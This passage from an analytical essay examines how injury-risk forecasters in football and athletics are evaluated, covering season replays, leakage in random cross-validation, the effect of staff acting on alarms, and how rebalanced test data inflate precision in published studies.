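The paper's text says the set of variables was stable from week 14, but the table shows a different set in week 15, so it settled in week 16. The instability was only partial, since average high-speed distance appeared in 14 of the 16 models. But a coach who asked why a player had been flagged could have got a different kind of answer in week 11 than in week 10.

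Rossi and colleagues converted the week-21 tree into rules for coaches and describe two of them as correct in 100% of cases. Those figures appear to come from data the tree was trained on, so the replay's 56% is a better guide to how often an alarm would be right.

The tree's success seems to be only partly due to flagging players who had recently returned from injury, which a club could do without a model. Fewer than half of the injuries it caught came immediately after a player's return, and a rule based on previous injury alone had very low precision.

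### Weak points in the replay

The replay seems to have used some information from the future. Average high-speed distance and the previous-injury measure are weighted averages in which recent sessions count for more. A setting called the span controls how quickly older sessions lose weight. With the chosen span of 6, the latest session gets 2/7 of the weight. Rossi and colleagues tried every span from 1 to 10 and picked the one with the best cross-validated results, apparently using data from the whole season. If so, even the forecasts for the first weeks depended on a span chosen partly from injuries in April and May.

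Those two averages account for 94% of the final tree's measured feature importance, so the span influences most of what the tree does. The effect on the score may still be small, because a span of 5 or 7 would give similar averages. Repeating the replay and choosing the span again each week from past data would show how large the effect is. For now, the result is slightly less trustworthy than one from a strict replay, though even a strict replay would have a wide margin of error with only 14 injuries.

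The data also differ from what a club would have at the start of a season. Italian league football starts in late summer, so the players were already mid-season in January. The records include no training from pre-season, when workloads change quickly.

The data are also sparse. The 952 player-sessions average about 41 a week, or fewer than two per player, and the GPS data cover training but not matches. A club that forecast injuries before every session and match would probably have more injury-free player-sessions for each injury, which would lower prevalence and probably precision too.

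### The savings estimate

Rossi and colleagues also estimated how much money the forecaster could have saved. Injuries caused 139 days of absence, which they valued at 83 euros a day, the minimum legal salary. They give the total as 11,583 euros, although 139 × 83 is 11,537. They estimate that preventing the nine injuries the forecaster caught would have avoided 107 days of absence and saved 8,881 euros, or 77% of the total.

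The tree predicted only nine of the 23 injuries (39%), so those nine must have been unusually long. They averaged about 12 days, while the others averaged between two and three. Only six injuries in the whole period kept a player out for more than five days, so the saving depends on a few cases.

The estimate assumes that resting a player costs nothing. Correcting this makes little difference on the paper's own terms. If the club lost one day of a player's time for each of the 16 alarms, the gain would fall from 107 days to 91. The cost would be higher if some of those days were match days, because a club loses much more than a day's minimum salary when a key player misses a match.

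It also assumes that every true alarm prevents an injury, and this assumption matters far more. If rest prevented only half of the absence, the gain would be about 38 days. If it prevented less than about 15%, the club would lose more days to rest than it saved. The replay provides no evidence about how much absence rest prevents, because nobody rested any of these players in response to an alarm. Rossi and colleagues write that the forecaster allows the prevention of more than half of the injuries, but the replay supports only the claim that the forecaster could have predicted them.

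### Comparison with a single later-period test

A single later-period test is much simpler, with only one model and one threshold to fit. Someone else can keep the test data until the model is final, which makes leakage easier to rule out. A replay repeats every step each week, so there are more chances to make a mistake. Researchers may also be tempted to rerun it with new settings until the result looks good, which amounts to fitting the model to the test season.

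In a single test, the model never learns from the test period. Weekly retraining on new examples could have let Carey and colleagues' models adjust gradually to the lower injury rate in their test season. Rossi and colleagues cite this growing supply of examples as an advantage of their method over that of Carey and colleagues. A single test period may also be unusual, and the researcher has no other period to compare it with.

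It is less clear that a replay estimates future performance more accurately. Cerqueira and colleagues compared 11 ways of testing a forecasting model on 62 real series of measurements. They used each method to estimate the model's error from the first 70% of each series, then compared the estimate with the model's error on the remaining 30%. The replay methods tended to overestimate the error.

The best method on average was a repeated later-period test, which picks several dates at random, trains a model on the data before each date and tests it on the data just after. A single later-period test also did well. Most of these series had thousands of readings, taken daily or more often, and the models predicted a number instead of a rare event, so the ranking may not apply to a season with a few dozen injuries. Still, it suggests that replaying a season week by week is not automatically better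 than testing once on a properly held-out season.

Clubs with several seasons of data can combine the two methods by training on the earlier seasons and replaying the last one with weekly retraining. This avoids the weak early models that hurt the Italian replay. Huth and colleagues also had data from earlier seasons when they replayed Barcelona's 2022/23 season.

Neither method can account for a sudden change. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* points out that if an abrupt shift happens after the data end, even a test in date order will greatly underestimate the model's errors. A new head coach who trains the players much harder could cause such a shift.

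### What happens when staff act on alarms

A replay uses a season in which nobody saw the alarms. When staff act on them, the outcomes change, and the usual scores can make a useful forecaster look bad. The table shows this for the invented squad. The forecaster raises the same 218 alarms in every row, 20 of them for players who would get injured if staff did nothing.

| Share of correctly predicted injuries that staff prevent | Injuries in the season | Apparent precision | Apparent recall |
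|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 9.2% | 50% |
| A quarter | 35 | 6.9% | 43% |
| Half | 30 | 4.6% | 33% |
| All | 20 | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the forecaster has halved the number of injuries, but every alarm looks false. An analyst with only the alarms and the injury records could not tell this forecaster from one with no skill.

Weekly retraining makes the problem worse. Each prevented injury enters the training data as an injury-free player-session, so the model learns to associate the warning signs with no injury. It may then stop raising alarms for those players. If staff train them normally as a result, the injuries can return. Recording what staff did after every alarm would let the modeller separately treat the player-sessions in which staff intervened. Deleting those sessions would remove many of the riskiest cases from the data.

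Decisions that staff made before there was a forecaster can distort a model's forecasts in the same way. If a club always gave players with tight hamstrings an easy day, few injuries would follow reports of tightness, and the model could learn to associate tightness with low risk. Its forecasts would describe the risk under the club's old habits, and would no longer hold if staff saw no alarm and put such a player through a full session.

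### Silent running and randomised alarms

One remedy is to run the forecaster live for a season without showing the alarms to anyone who makes decisions about players. In a silent trial like this, staff cannot act on a correct alarm and prevent the injury, which would make the alarm look false. The trial also tests problems that a replay can miss, because the forecaster has to work with the data available on the morning of a session, when questionnaires may be late and GPS files may have failed to upload. Nobody can tune the model on the injuries it has to predict, because they have not happened yet.

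A silent trial means waiting a season for results. Staff might also object to hiding a warning about a player who then gets hurt, and that objection is stronger if half of the warnings are right than if only one in eleven is. A silent trial also can't show whether acting on the warnings would help.

A club could have a computer decide at random whether to pass each of the forecaster's alarms on to staff. The hidden alarms would show how often the forecaster was right, and the difference in injury rates between hidden and passed-on alarms would show the effect of acting on them. The comparison needs to cover several weeks after each alarm. A player who rests on Tuesday can't get hurt in Tuesday's session, so next-session injuries would fall even if rest only postponed them.

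The obstacle is that the trial would need many alarms. Suppose 9.2% of the invented squad's hidden alarms led to an injury, and acting on an alarm cut that to 4.6%. By a standard calculation, the trial would need about 470 alarms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and this squad would take more than four seasons to produce them. The true number would be higher, because a follow-up of several weeks would also pick up injuries unrelated to the alarm, and because repeated alarms for the same player are not independent. Several clubs would therefore have to run the trial together.

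### Live forecasts in French athletics

Dandrieux, Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Association between the use of daily injury risk estimation feedback (I-REF)*, tested a live forecaster with track and field athletes in France. The athletes filled in questionnaires on a website every morning and evening. After four weeks of data collection, the site began to show them their estimated risk of injury for the next day, which they could act on. The researchers retrained the model, a random forest, every week for the remaining 34 weeks. They describe their study as the first to examine whether using such feedback is associated with fewer injuries.

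The forecaster's AUROC averaged a modest 0.63. Athletes viewed 57% of their forecasts on average, and rated how much they used them to adapt their training at 36 out of 100. In the main analysis of 112 athletes, that rating was not significantly associated with injury burden (days with an injury per 1,000 hours of athletics).

A further analysis left out athletes who had answered fewer than 9% of the daily questionnaires. Among the remaining 76, each ten-point increase in reported use was associated with an injury burden about 17% lower. The paper reports 19% because it multiplies the effect of one point by ten instead of compounding it. This is weak evidence, because the researchers repeated the analysis for every possible minimum response rate.

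Missing answers are an even bigger problem. Athletes completed both questionnaires on only 31% of days. Greater use of the forecasts was associated with a lower injury burden when Dandrieux and colleagues assumed no injuries on the missing days, but with a higher burden when they assumed an injury on every missing day.

The study was not randomised, so athletes who paid attention to the forecasts may have been more careful anyway. The researchers also did not record how athletes changed their training. Some may have rested after a high estimate or trained harder after a low one, and either reaction could have affected both the number of injuries and the AUROC.

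The same group then planned a randomised trial for March to July 2025. *Effect of an unsupervised multidomain intervention integrating education, exercises, psychological techniques* (Iatropoulos, Dandrieux and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan to divide athletes into two equal groups. One group would get daily injury forecasts, educational videos, exercise programmes and stress-management recordings, and the other would get none of these.

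The trial can show whether the whole package reduces injuries, but it can't isolate the effect of the forecasts. Iatropoulos and colleagues defend the design by arguing that injuries have many interacting causes, which studying one component at a time would not capture. A third group given everything except the forecasts would have separated their effect, but the trial would have needed more athletes. Athletes in the control group also fill in the daily questionnaire, so the researchers could run a silent trial within the randomised one by calculating forecasts for these athletes without showing them the results.

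## Does random cross-validation overstate performance?

The Italian replay tested its forecaster on only 14 injuries, because it used the first weeks to train the model. Random cross-validation uses every injury once as a test case, but the model may also learn from later data that no club could have had at the time.

### The case for random cross-validation

Ten-fold cross-validation splits the data into ten random parts, or "folds", and tests on each in turn, so it would test the invented squad's forecaster on all 40 injuries. If the forecaster's true recall is 50%, the measured recall would be between about 35% and 65% in 95% of seasons. A test on the last ten weeks alone would include about ten injuries, which would widen the range to roughly 20% to 80%. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), which forecasts which software flaws attackers will exploit, names this as a drawback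 of its own date-ordered test.

Researchers can also repeat cross-validation with new random divisions. Rossi and colleagues used only two folds, to avoid having too few injuries in each, and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. *Predicting ACL Injury Using Machine Learning* (Jauhiainen, Kauppi and colleagues, 2022) used 100 repetitions on pre-season tests of 791 female handball and football players, 60 of whom later tore a knee ligament. AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.69 across repetitions and methods, so a single division could have made the tests look worthless or fairly useful. The best model averaged 0.63, which was better than chance when compared with models trained on shuffled labels.

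Repeating cross-validation with new random splits averages out the luck of any one split, but it adds no injuries to the data. The usual confidence intervals also ignore the fact that the folds share most of their training data. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, checked such intervals on about 2,000 datasets and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 55% of the time.

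Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, proved that random folds are valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. An autoregressive model forecasts a series from its own past values, such as tomorrow's temperature from last week's temperatures. Neighbouring rows in such data share most of their inputs, but a training row reveals information about a test row's outcome only if the parts of the two outcomes that the model can't explain are related. In the paper's experiments, random cross-validation compared favourably with testing on later data. R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016) applies the result to any model whose inputs are past values of the quantity it forecasts, including many machine learning models.

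An injury forecaster doesn't meet these conditions. Most of its inputs are training loads, not past injuries, and its errors are probably correlated, for example when a player carries an unreported calf problem for two weeks. Bergmeir himself cautions in *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, that many series change over time, as the Australian club's injury rate did. *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* (2025) disputes even the narrower claim, arguing that cross-validation on time series is in general biased even under these conditions.

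### Overlapping windows and repeated labels

A player's 28-day average loads for Tuesday and Wednesday share 27 of their 28 days. Even if daily loads were unrelated, the two averages would have a correlation of 27/28, or 0.96. In random ten-fold cross-validation, there is a 99% chance that the training data include at least one of the sessions just before and after a given test session for the same player. With two folds, the chance is 75%.

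In their 2021 review, Rossi and colleagues argue that random cross-validation makes forecasting too easy, because the model has trained on an almost identical example. How much that example helps depends on the label. Suppose a player trains every day and gets hurt on Thursday. If the label records whether the player is injured in the next session, Wednesday's row is positive and Tuesday's is negative, though their inputs are nearly the same. A model that had memorised Tuesday's row would wrongly forecast on Wednesday that the player would not be injured the next day. Overlapping inputs can therefore mislead a model about injury cases, even if they help it with the others.

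A label that covers several days removes this protection. With "injury in the next five days", Tuesday and Wednesday are both positive because of the same injury, so a model that has memorised one can get the other right. Carey and colleagues had 321 non-contact injuries in their two training seasons, and the five-day label turned them into 1,601 positive rows, or about five per injury. If an injury's five rows are assigned at random to ten folds, each row has a 99.99% chance of being tested on a model trained on at least one of the other four. A high score could mean only that the model has memorised the injuries in its training data.

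Carey and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation only to tune their models and calculated their published scores on the following season's data. There, the five-day models had mean AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57, close to guessing. The random folds could still have harmed the tuning by favouring settings that overfit. One of the more flexible models, a support vector machine for next-session injuries, fitted its training data almost perfectly but performed poorly on the later season.

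The simplest protection is to keep neighbouring rows together. *A Frequency-Aware Dual-Stream Deep Learning Framework for Athlete Workload Monitoring* assigns each athlete to the training, validation or test set before cutting the records into 28-game windows, so an athlete's consecutive windows are never split between sets. Researchers who want to keep every player in the training data can instead assign whole months to folds and leave a gap between training and test months as long as the label's window.

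A season simulation also has some overlap between training and test data. On the Monday after a weekly retraining, a player's 28-day average shares 27 days with Sunday's, and by the following Sunday it still shares 21. Rossi and colleagues consider this overlap "marginal" because the simulation reproduces what happens in a real club. This is a good argument as long as the simulation leaves a gap between training and test data when labels cover several days.

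### Players, dates and preprocessing

A random split usually puts each player in both the training and the test data. In the Irish rugby data, two players had nine injuries each and 26 had none. A model with inputs such as height, body mass and age can learn to recognise the injury-prone players. A club forecasting injuries in its own squad can legitimately use players' past injuries, but random cross-validation also leaks information from later ones. If a player injures a calf in October, March and April, it can forecast the October injury with a model trained on the other two.

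Random cross-validation can also leak information about a date through teammates. Suppose several players pull muscles in the week after a long flight. Their training loads that week look alike, so a model trained on some of these players can learn the pattern and give the others high risk scores.

*RainCheck* (2026) measured this effect in forecasts of next-day rain at weather stations in Bangladesh. For each test record, a random split puts about 80% of the other stations' records from that day in the training data. A model given only the station and the date had an AUROC of 0.849 when tested on later years and 0.867 under a random split. A random forest given the same inputs reached 0.889 under the random split, higher than any model tested on later years, including those that used the previous week's rainfall. A reader who saw only the random-split results would wrongly conclude that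 the date predicts rain better than recent weather does.

Fitting preprocessing on all the data also leaks information, but Roth measured several such mistakes and found that most hardly matter. Fitting scaling and similar steps this way changed AUROC by no more than about 0.005. Selecting features before splitting was almost harmless when there were few of them, but it raised AUROC by 0.018 on average when there was more than one feature for every ten rows, and by up to 0.10 on single datasets. Rossi and colleagues had 55 inputs for 952 player-sessions, or about one for every 17 rows, but with only 23 injuries the danger may be greater than that ratio suggests. In their review, they rightly advise modellers to select features within each training fold, and resampling should be done there too.

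A larger error in Roth's experiments came from trying several models and reporting the one with the best test score, which raised AUROC by about 0.04 on average. Splitting the data by date does not prevent this.

### Splits by athlete, date and club

In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb and colleagues argue for splitting medical data by person instead of by record. Little's reply, in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, points out that this assumes the finished model will only make predictions about people who were not in its training data. That is true of many diagnostic tools, but a club's injury forecaster mostly makes predictions about players already in its training data, so its evaluators may need a different split.

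| What the researcher splits | What the test estimates | What the model can still learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Player-sessions, at random | How well it fills gaps in seasons it has already seen | The same players' neighbouring and later sessions |
| Athletes | How well it works for a new player | Other players' sessions on the same and later dates |
| Dates | How well it works later, mostly for the same squad | Only the past, as in a real club |
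| Clubs | How well it transfers to another club | Other clubs' sessions on the same and later dates |

Random cross-validation was a reasonable choice in the knee-ligament study by Jauhiainen and colleagues. Each athlete had only one row in the data, so splitting at random was the same as splitting by athlete.

Qiao and Tian (2026), in *Explainable temporal deep learning for athlete-independent classification of injury-labeled days*, divided 74 Dutch distance runners into five groups and tested models on each group after training them on the other four. The data covered about seven years and 42,766 athlete-days, 1.36% of which had an injury label. A neural network had an AUROC of 0.596 and a logistic regression 0.619. The network's Brier score was only 0.15% better than that of a forecast giving everyone the base rate. Training history alone was therefore a very weak predictor of injury in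 new runners.

Qiao and Tian then kept only every seventh day, so that no two of a runner's seven-day histories overlapped, and refitted the models for each of the seven possible starting days. The network's mean AUROC fell to 0.469 and the logistic regression's to 0.517. They suggest that overlap may explain the earlier, better result, but no runner was in both the training and the test data, so no histories overlapped between the two. Keeping every seventh day also left an average of only 83 injury-labelled days for training, validation and testing combined, and the smaller dataset could explain much of the drop. Repeating the analysis on equally small blocks of consecutive days, whose histories still overlap, would help distinguish between these explanations.

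They also raise a problem that no way of splitting the data can solve. If one injury is labelled on several days, the rest days after the first label become inputs for predicting the next label. The model can then detect an injury that has already happened, even in runners who were not in the training data.

*Time-to-Injury Forecasting in Elite Female Football* (2026) tested its model in two ways on data from 37 players with 43 injuries. It reported the C-index, which is roughly the chance that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two cases leads to an injury sooner. Training on the first 80% of the data and testing on the rest gave a C-index of 0.762. When the researchers held out one player at a time, the results varied widely, with a gap of 0.192 between the upper and lower quartiles and a best score of 0.974. Much of that spread could be chance, because there was little more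 than one injury per player.

When data are split by date, the test set can include both returning and new players. The club Carey and colleagues studied had unusually many new players in the test season because long suspensions had removed much of the old squad. Ten of the season's 13 hamstring injuries were to newcomers. The hamstring models seemed to work better for returning players, but Carey and colleagues note that this group's three injuries are too few to rely on.

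In the rugby study, Leckey and colleagues included only players with data in all three seasons, which left 129 of the 281 who had played a match. Their later-period test therefore had no newcomers. It also excluded players who left or retired before the final season, perhaps because of injury. A club could not have known in advance who those players would be, so selecting players this way uses future information even when the data are split by date.

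Leckey and colleagues pooled data from four provincial teams, so they could also have trained on three teams and tested on the fourth. Such a test would show a club whether it could use a forecaster before it had recorded many injuries of its own.

### How often researchers test by date

Tsenos and colleagues, who found that only three of their 11 team-sport studies tested by date, also list how each study tested its models:

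| Main test listed | Studies |
|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 6 |
| One validation set or percentage split | 4 |
| A later season | 1 |

The study that used a later season is by Carey and colleagues. The list places Rossi and colleagues under cross-validation and omits their season replay. Readers cannot tell from a description such as "80% training, 20% testing" whether the researchers split the data by date or at random. Tsenos and colleagues also found that tests on an independent dataset were rare.

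### How large is the gap?

Few studies test by date, so there are few direct comparisons between that method and random cross-validation on injury data. The most detailed is in the rugby study. Leckey and colleagues ran three-fold cross-validation on data from before 1 October 2023, then tested the same five types of model on the rest of the 2023/24 season.

| Model | Cross-validated AUROC | Later AUROC | Change |
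|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.49 | 0.58 | +0.09 |
| Support vector machine | 0.59 | 0.52 | −0.07 |
| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| XGBoost | 0.58 | 0.61 | +0.03 |
| CatBoost | 0.61 | 0.66 | +0.05 |

Three models did better on the later data than in cross-validation, and two did worse. Their average score was slightly higher on the later data (0.590, up from 0.578), so there is no sign here that cross-validation overstated performance.

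The comparison could easily miss a moderate overstatement, though, because with 54 injuries in the later period, chance alone can move an AUROC by about 0.08 in either direction. Leckey and colleagues attribute the largest change, which was for logistic regression, to this kind of variation.

The two columns differ in more than the type of split. Cross-validation used only the earlier period, so the two sets of scores cover different injuries. Each cross-validated model trained on about 138 injuries and each final model on 207, which would tend to improve the later scores. The last season may also have been easier to forecast. These effects could have hidden some leakage.

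Choosing the best model from the table is also risky. Cross-validation would have favoured the random forest, which scored 0.58 on later data. CatBoost's 0.66 is the highest of five scores on the same 54 injuries, so it is probably partly due to luck.

The gap is also small for Rossi and colleagues' decision tree, whose F1 was about 0.62 in random cross-validation and 0.60 in the weekly replay. But the replay had so few injuries that a difference of one or two correct alarms would change its F1 noticeably.

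*Predictive Modeling of Hamstring Strain Injuries in Elite Australian Footballers* (Ruddy, Shield and colleagues, 2018) found that performance fell when models were tested on a different year. Models built and tested on 2015 data had a median AUROC of 0.57, while models trained on one year and tested on another had a median of 0.52. The 2015 results ranged from 0.24 to 0.92, so a single lucky split could have made the forecasts look very accurate. The models used known risk factors instead of daily training loads, so overlapping workload windows can't explain the fall. Differences between the two years are a more likely cause.

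Larger datasets from outside sport give a better idea of the typical gap. Roth compared random cross-validation with testing in date order on 14 datasets with real timestamps. Models tested in date order have less training data in the early steps, so Roth added a control with the same training sizes but shuffled dates. The random order still raised AUROC by 0.023 on average, though only about eight of the 14 datasets showed an increase. For credit card fraud, which is also rare, the gap was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 transactions but only 0.013 on the full 284,000, so a large gap in a small sample of rare events can be misleading.

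Some models benefit more from leakage than others. *Predicting insect outbreaks using machine learning*, a study of pine beetles, found that one model's AUROC was 10% higher with a random split than on held-out data. That model forecasts each case from the most similar cases in its training data, so near-copies of test cases help it. When Roth put copies of test rows into the training data, decision trees and nearest-neighbour models gained the most, and logistic regression was among those that gained least. Injury studies that combine a flexible model, a label covering several days and random folds are therefore the most likely to report inflated scores.

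For next-session forecasts, the evidence suggests that random cross-validation usually overstates AUROC by a few hundredths or less. That matters when models score only about 0.60, because an overstatement of 0.03 would be nearly a third of their apparent advantage over guessing, which scores 0.50. But a test on a later period would need about 800 injuries to measure AUROC to within 0.02, and the invented squad would take 20 seasons to have that many.

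A paired comparison would need fewer injuries than an unpaired one. The researcher would forecast every injury in a season twice, once with a model trained on random folds and once with a model trained only on earlier data, using the same number of player-sessions each time. Both scores would come from the same injuries, so much of the chance variation would cancel out. Any club with a few seasons of records could run this comparison.

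## Do precision scores from rebalanced data hold at the real injury rate?

Because injuries are so rare, many modellers increase the share of injury cases in their data before training. If the test data is rebalanced too, the reported precision applies to a squad that gets injured far more often than any real one. This can happen even when the data is split by date.

### How resampling and class weights work

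The invented squad's season has 40 player-sessions followed by an injury and 3,960 without one. A modeller can even up the two classes in several ways:

- Random undersampling keeps the 40 injury cases and a random 40 of the others, which throws away 99% of the injury-free data.
- Random oversampling copies the injury cases until there are 3,960 of them, or 99 of each on average.
- SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates new injury cases that lie between real ones.
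- ADASYN (adaptive synthetic sampling) works like SMOTE but creates more cases where injury-free player-sessions surround the real injuries.
- Class weights leave the data alone and make an error on an injury case count more during training, here 99 times as much.

SMOTE takes a real injury case, picks one of its nearest neighbours among the other injury cases (usually from the nearest five), and places a new case at a random point on the line between them. Suppose one injured player ran 800 metres at high speed and had no previous injuries, while another ran 1,200 metres and had two. A synthetic case a quarter of the way from the first player to the second would have 900 metres and 0.5 previous injuries. Modellers can round such values or use a version of SMOTE designed for mixed data.

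Rebalancing methods add no information about injuries. Rossi and colleagues tuned their decision tree on part of the data, which had 279 non-injury cases and seven injuries. To balance the two classes, ADASYN had to create about 270 synthetic injuries from those seven.

The argument for rebalancing is that an algorithm trained to minimise errors can do very well by ignoring the rare class. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated data in which 1% of cases had the event. Logistic regression with an alarm threshold of 50% typically detected none of these events. Rebalancing the training data raised recall, but so did lowering the threshold. They conclude that imbalance is not a problem in itself, because modellers can choose a threshold other than 50%.

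### Training data, test data and the split

Resampling only the training data is legitimate. The test data keep the real injury rate, so precision measured on them applies at that rate. In cross-validation, the modeller has to split the data first and then resample each training set separately.

Resampling before the split causes leakage. If the modeller copies each of the squad's injuries 99 times and then divides the data into ten random folds, every injury in a test fold almost certainly has copies in the training data. SMOTE generates similar cases instead of exact copies, but the effect is much the same. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, a study of predictions from medical images, includes a simulation with purely random data. AUROC was about 0.5, the chance level, when SMOTE was applied correctly, but the models seemed to perform much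 better when it was applied before the split.

Undersampling before the split leaks much less because it creates no copies. In the same study's real datasets, resampling before the split made the Brier score look better by up to 0.184 with methods that add cases, but by at most 0.043 with undersampling.

However, undersampling before the split still gives the test data an artificial injury rate. When half the test cases are injuries, the precision of the squad's forecaster rises from 9.2% at the real injury rate to 91%, and its F1 rises from 0.155 to 0.645. Its recall, false positive rate and AUROC stay the same on average.

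### Converting precision to the real rate

The odds form of the precision formula gives the correction. If q is the prevalence in the test data and p is the real one, then

real precision odds = test precision odds × [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

On balanced data, q / (1 − q) is 1, so the correction multiplies the odds implied by the precision by the real odds of injury. A precision of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 1%, the real odds of injury are 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a precision of 8.3%.

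| Precision on balanced data | At 2.4% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 9.0% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 18% | 8.3% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 32% | 16% | 5.4% |
| 99% | 71% | 50% | 23% |

The conversion assumes that the test set's injuries are real and that its non-injury cases are a random sample of real non-injury cases. It can't correct a score measured on synthetic injuries, because recall may be much higher on those than on real injuries.

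A small balanced test set also makes precision at the real injury rate very uncertain. If the squad's forecaster raises two false alarms on 40 injury-free cases, the measured false positive rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%. Even if recall were known to be exactly 50%, precision at the real rate could be anywhere from 3% to 45%. Including the discarded injury-free cases in the test set would have narrowed that range without collecting new data.

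### The cross-validated results of Rossi and colleagues

The same formula can be used to check published results. In random cross-validation, Rossi and colleagues report a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.80 for their decision tree. They also report a recall of 0.87 on the non-injury class, which means a false positive rate of 13%. At their prevalence of 2.4%, these two rates give

precision = (0.024 × 0.80) / (0.024 × 0.80 + 0.976 × 0.13) = 0.13

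which is about a quarter of the reported figure. Each test fold had about 333 player-sessions and eight injuries. At the reported rates, the tree would catch six or seven of the injuries and raise about 42 false alarms. A precision of 0.50 would allow only six or seven false alarms, and recall on the non-injury class would then be 0.98.

All three figures can be right only if about 14% of the test cases were injuries. The reported precision of the "no injury" forecasts, 0.96, points to a similar share, about 15%. If only 2.4% of the cases were injuries, that precision would be 0.99.

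The discrepancy affects only the models that Rossi and colleagues trained. The formula reproduces the reported precision for the fixed rules in the same table.

| Forecaster | Recall | False positive rate | Reported precision | Precision from the formula at 2.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 80% | 13% | 50% | 13% |
| Random forest | 87% | 10% | 41% | 18% |
| Logistic regression | 60% | 39% | 18% | 4% |
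| Previous injury only | 43% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Workload-ratio rule | 91% | 57% | 4% | 4% |

Rossi and colleagues state that they did not oversample the test fold, so synthetic injuries in the test data should not be the cause of the discrepancy. Averaging may explain it, because the trained models' figures are means over 10,000 repetitions, and the mean of many precisions need not equal the precision calculated from mean recall and a mean false positive rate.

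Averaging probably can't explain a gap this large, though. Precision had a standard deviation of 0.11. A run one standard deviation below the mean, with a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.80, would have a false positive rate of only about 3%. To raise the mean rate to 13%, many runs would need so many more false alarms that their precision would be close to zero, and precision would then have varied much more than it did.

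The supplement to the preprint by Rossi and colleagues adds to the suspicion that the test data were rebalanced. For models trained without ADASYN, the precision of the "no injury" forecasts is 0.98 or 0.99, as expected at the real injury rate. For models trained with ADASYN but without feature selection, it falls to between 0.83 and 0.93. At the real injury rate, a "no injury" forecast for a randomly chosen player-session would be right about 98% of the time, so these models would be worse than guessing, even though their AUROCs are above 0.7. A test set with many extra injuries would produce this pattern.

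The supplement also contradicts itself:

| Model, without feature selection | Precision and recall in the text | Precision and recall in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with ADASYN | 0.88 and 0.92 | 0.57 and 0.72 |
| Decision tree without resampling | 0.70 and 0.47 | 0.42 and 0.66 |
| Random forest without resampling | 0.88 and 0.60 | 0.38 and 0.72 |

The journal article has the same main results as the preprint, including the 0.50, 0.80 and 0.87, so it doesn't resolve the mismatch.

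The three figures are very unlikely to describe one set of forecasts at the real injury rate, but we can't tell from the arithmetic which of them is wrong. The precision could be correct and the non-injury recall mistaken. The weekly replay offers some support for this, since its reported precision implies seven false alarms, while a false positive rate of 13% would have produced about 85. A club would get roughly one false alarm a week if the precision is right and five if the recall is right. Rossi and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the counts of true and false positives and negatives for each test fold.

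One decision tree in the supplement has scores that fit the real injury rate, and the text and table agree on them. Rossi and colleagues trained it without resampling, on three selected features. Its precision was 0.74 and its recall was 0.56, which means it detected about 13 of the 23 injuries and raised four or five false alarms. But they seem to have selected the features using all the data before cross-validation, so these scores may be inflated.

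### An AUPRC of 83% at a Portuguese club

Even without resampling, injuries can be unrealistically common in test data if researchers collect too few non-injury cases. Martins, Sarmento and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Muscle Injury Risk in Professional Football*, followed a Portuguese club for four seasons and recorded 97 muscle injuries. Their best model, a nearest-neighbour method called KStar, used players' average workloads over the four weeks before an injury and had an AUPRC of 83%. That would be extraordinary if only 1% of cases were followed by an injury.

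Their data for this model contain 59 injury cases and only 69 non-injury cases, so random scores would have an AUPRC of about 46%. Another of their models flagged nearly every case, injured or not, and its AUPRC was 46%.

They also applied SMOTE before training, but this does not seem to have affected the test folds. By the precision formula, KStar's recall of 69%, specificity of 76% and precision of 71% imply a prevalence of about 46%, the same as in the original data.

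The choice of non-injury cases is a more serious problem. Martins and colleagues define them as all other periods not followed by an injury. Four seasons of a full squad should supply about a thousand separate four-week periods, but there are only 69 non-injury cases. These cases also have identical statistics in the two-week, four-week and whole-season datasets. Total distance, for example, averages 4,981.17 metres with a standard deviation of 549.08 in all three. The non-injury cases therefore appear to be season averages, while the injury cases are averages over a few weeks.

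A model can distinguish injury cases from non-injury cases without learning anything about injuries, because workloads measured over four weeks vary more than those measured over a season. The standard deviation of total distance was 1,349 metres for the four-week injury cases, more than twice that of the non-injury cases. A flexible model could learn to classify unusual workloads as injuries.

On the season dataset, which uses season averages for both classes, KStar's AUROC falls from 81% to 48%, slightly worse than guessing. The AUROC of the ordinary logistic model, which is less able to exploit a difference in spread, falls only from 71% to 63%. The drop in KStar's score isn't conclusive, because the season dataset has 27 injury cases and no information about the weeks before an injury. But we would expect such a drop if KStar had mostly learned to recognise short periods.

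Martins and colleagues also claim better precision than Rossi and colleagues, because their neural network reached 67% compared with 50%. The two figures come from test data with very different injury rates. At a prevalence of 2.4%, the network's precision would fall from 67% to about 5.5%. The Portuguese club had 97 muscle injuries in about 24,000 hours of training and matches, which is roughly 0.5% of player-sessions. At that prevalence, KStar's recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 1.4%, and even that requires both rates to hold for real four-week periods without an injury.

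### Does resampling help on untouched test data?

Carey and colleagues tried both undersampling and SMOTE on their two training seasons and tested the models on an unaltered third season. The support vector machine improved with both methods. Undersampling made every other type of model worse, and for hamstring injuries it left only 72 of the 9,203 training records. SMOTE made little difference to the other models. Carey and colleagues suggest that synthetic injuries don't help if future injuries look unlike past ones. Both methods also made the results vary more from run to run, since each run discarded different data.

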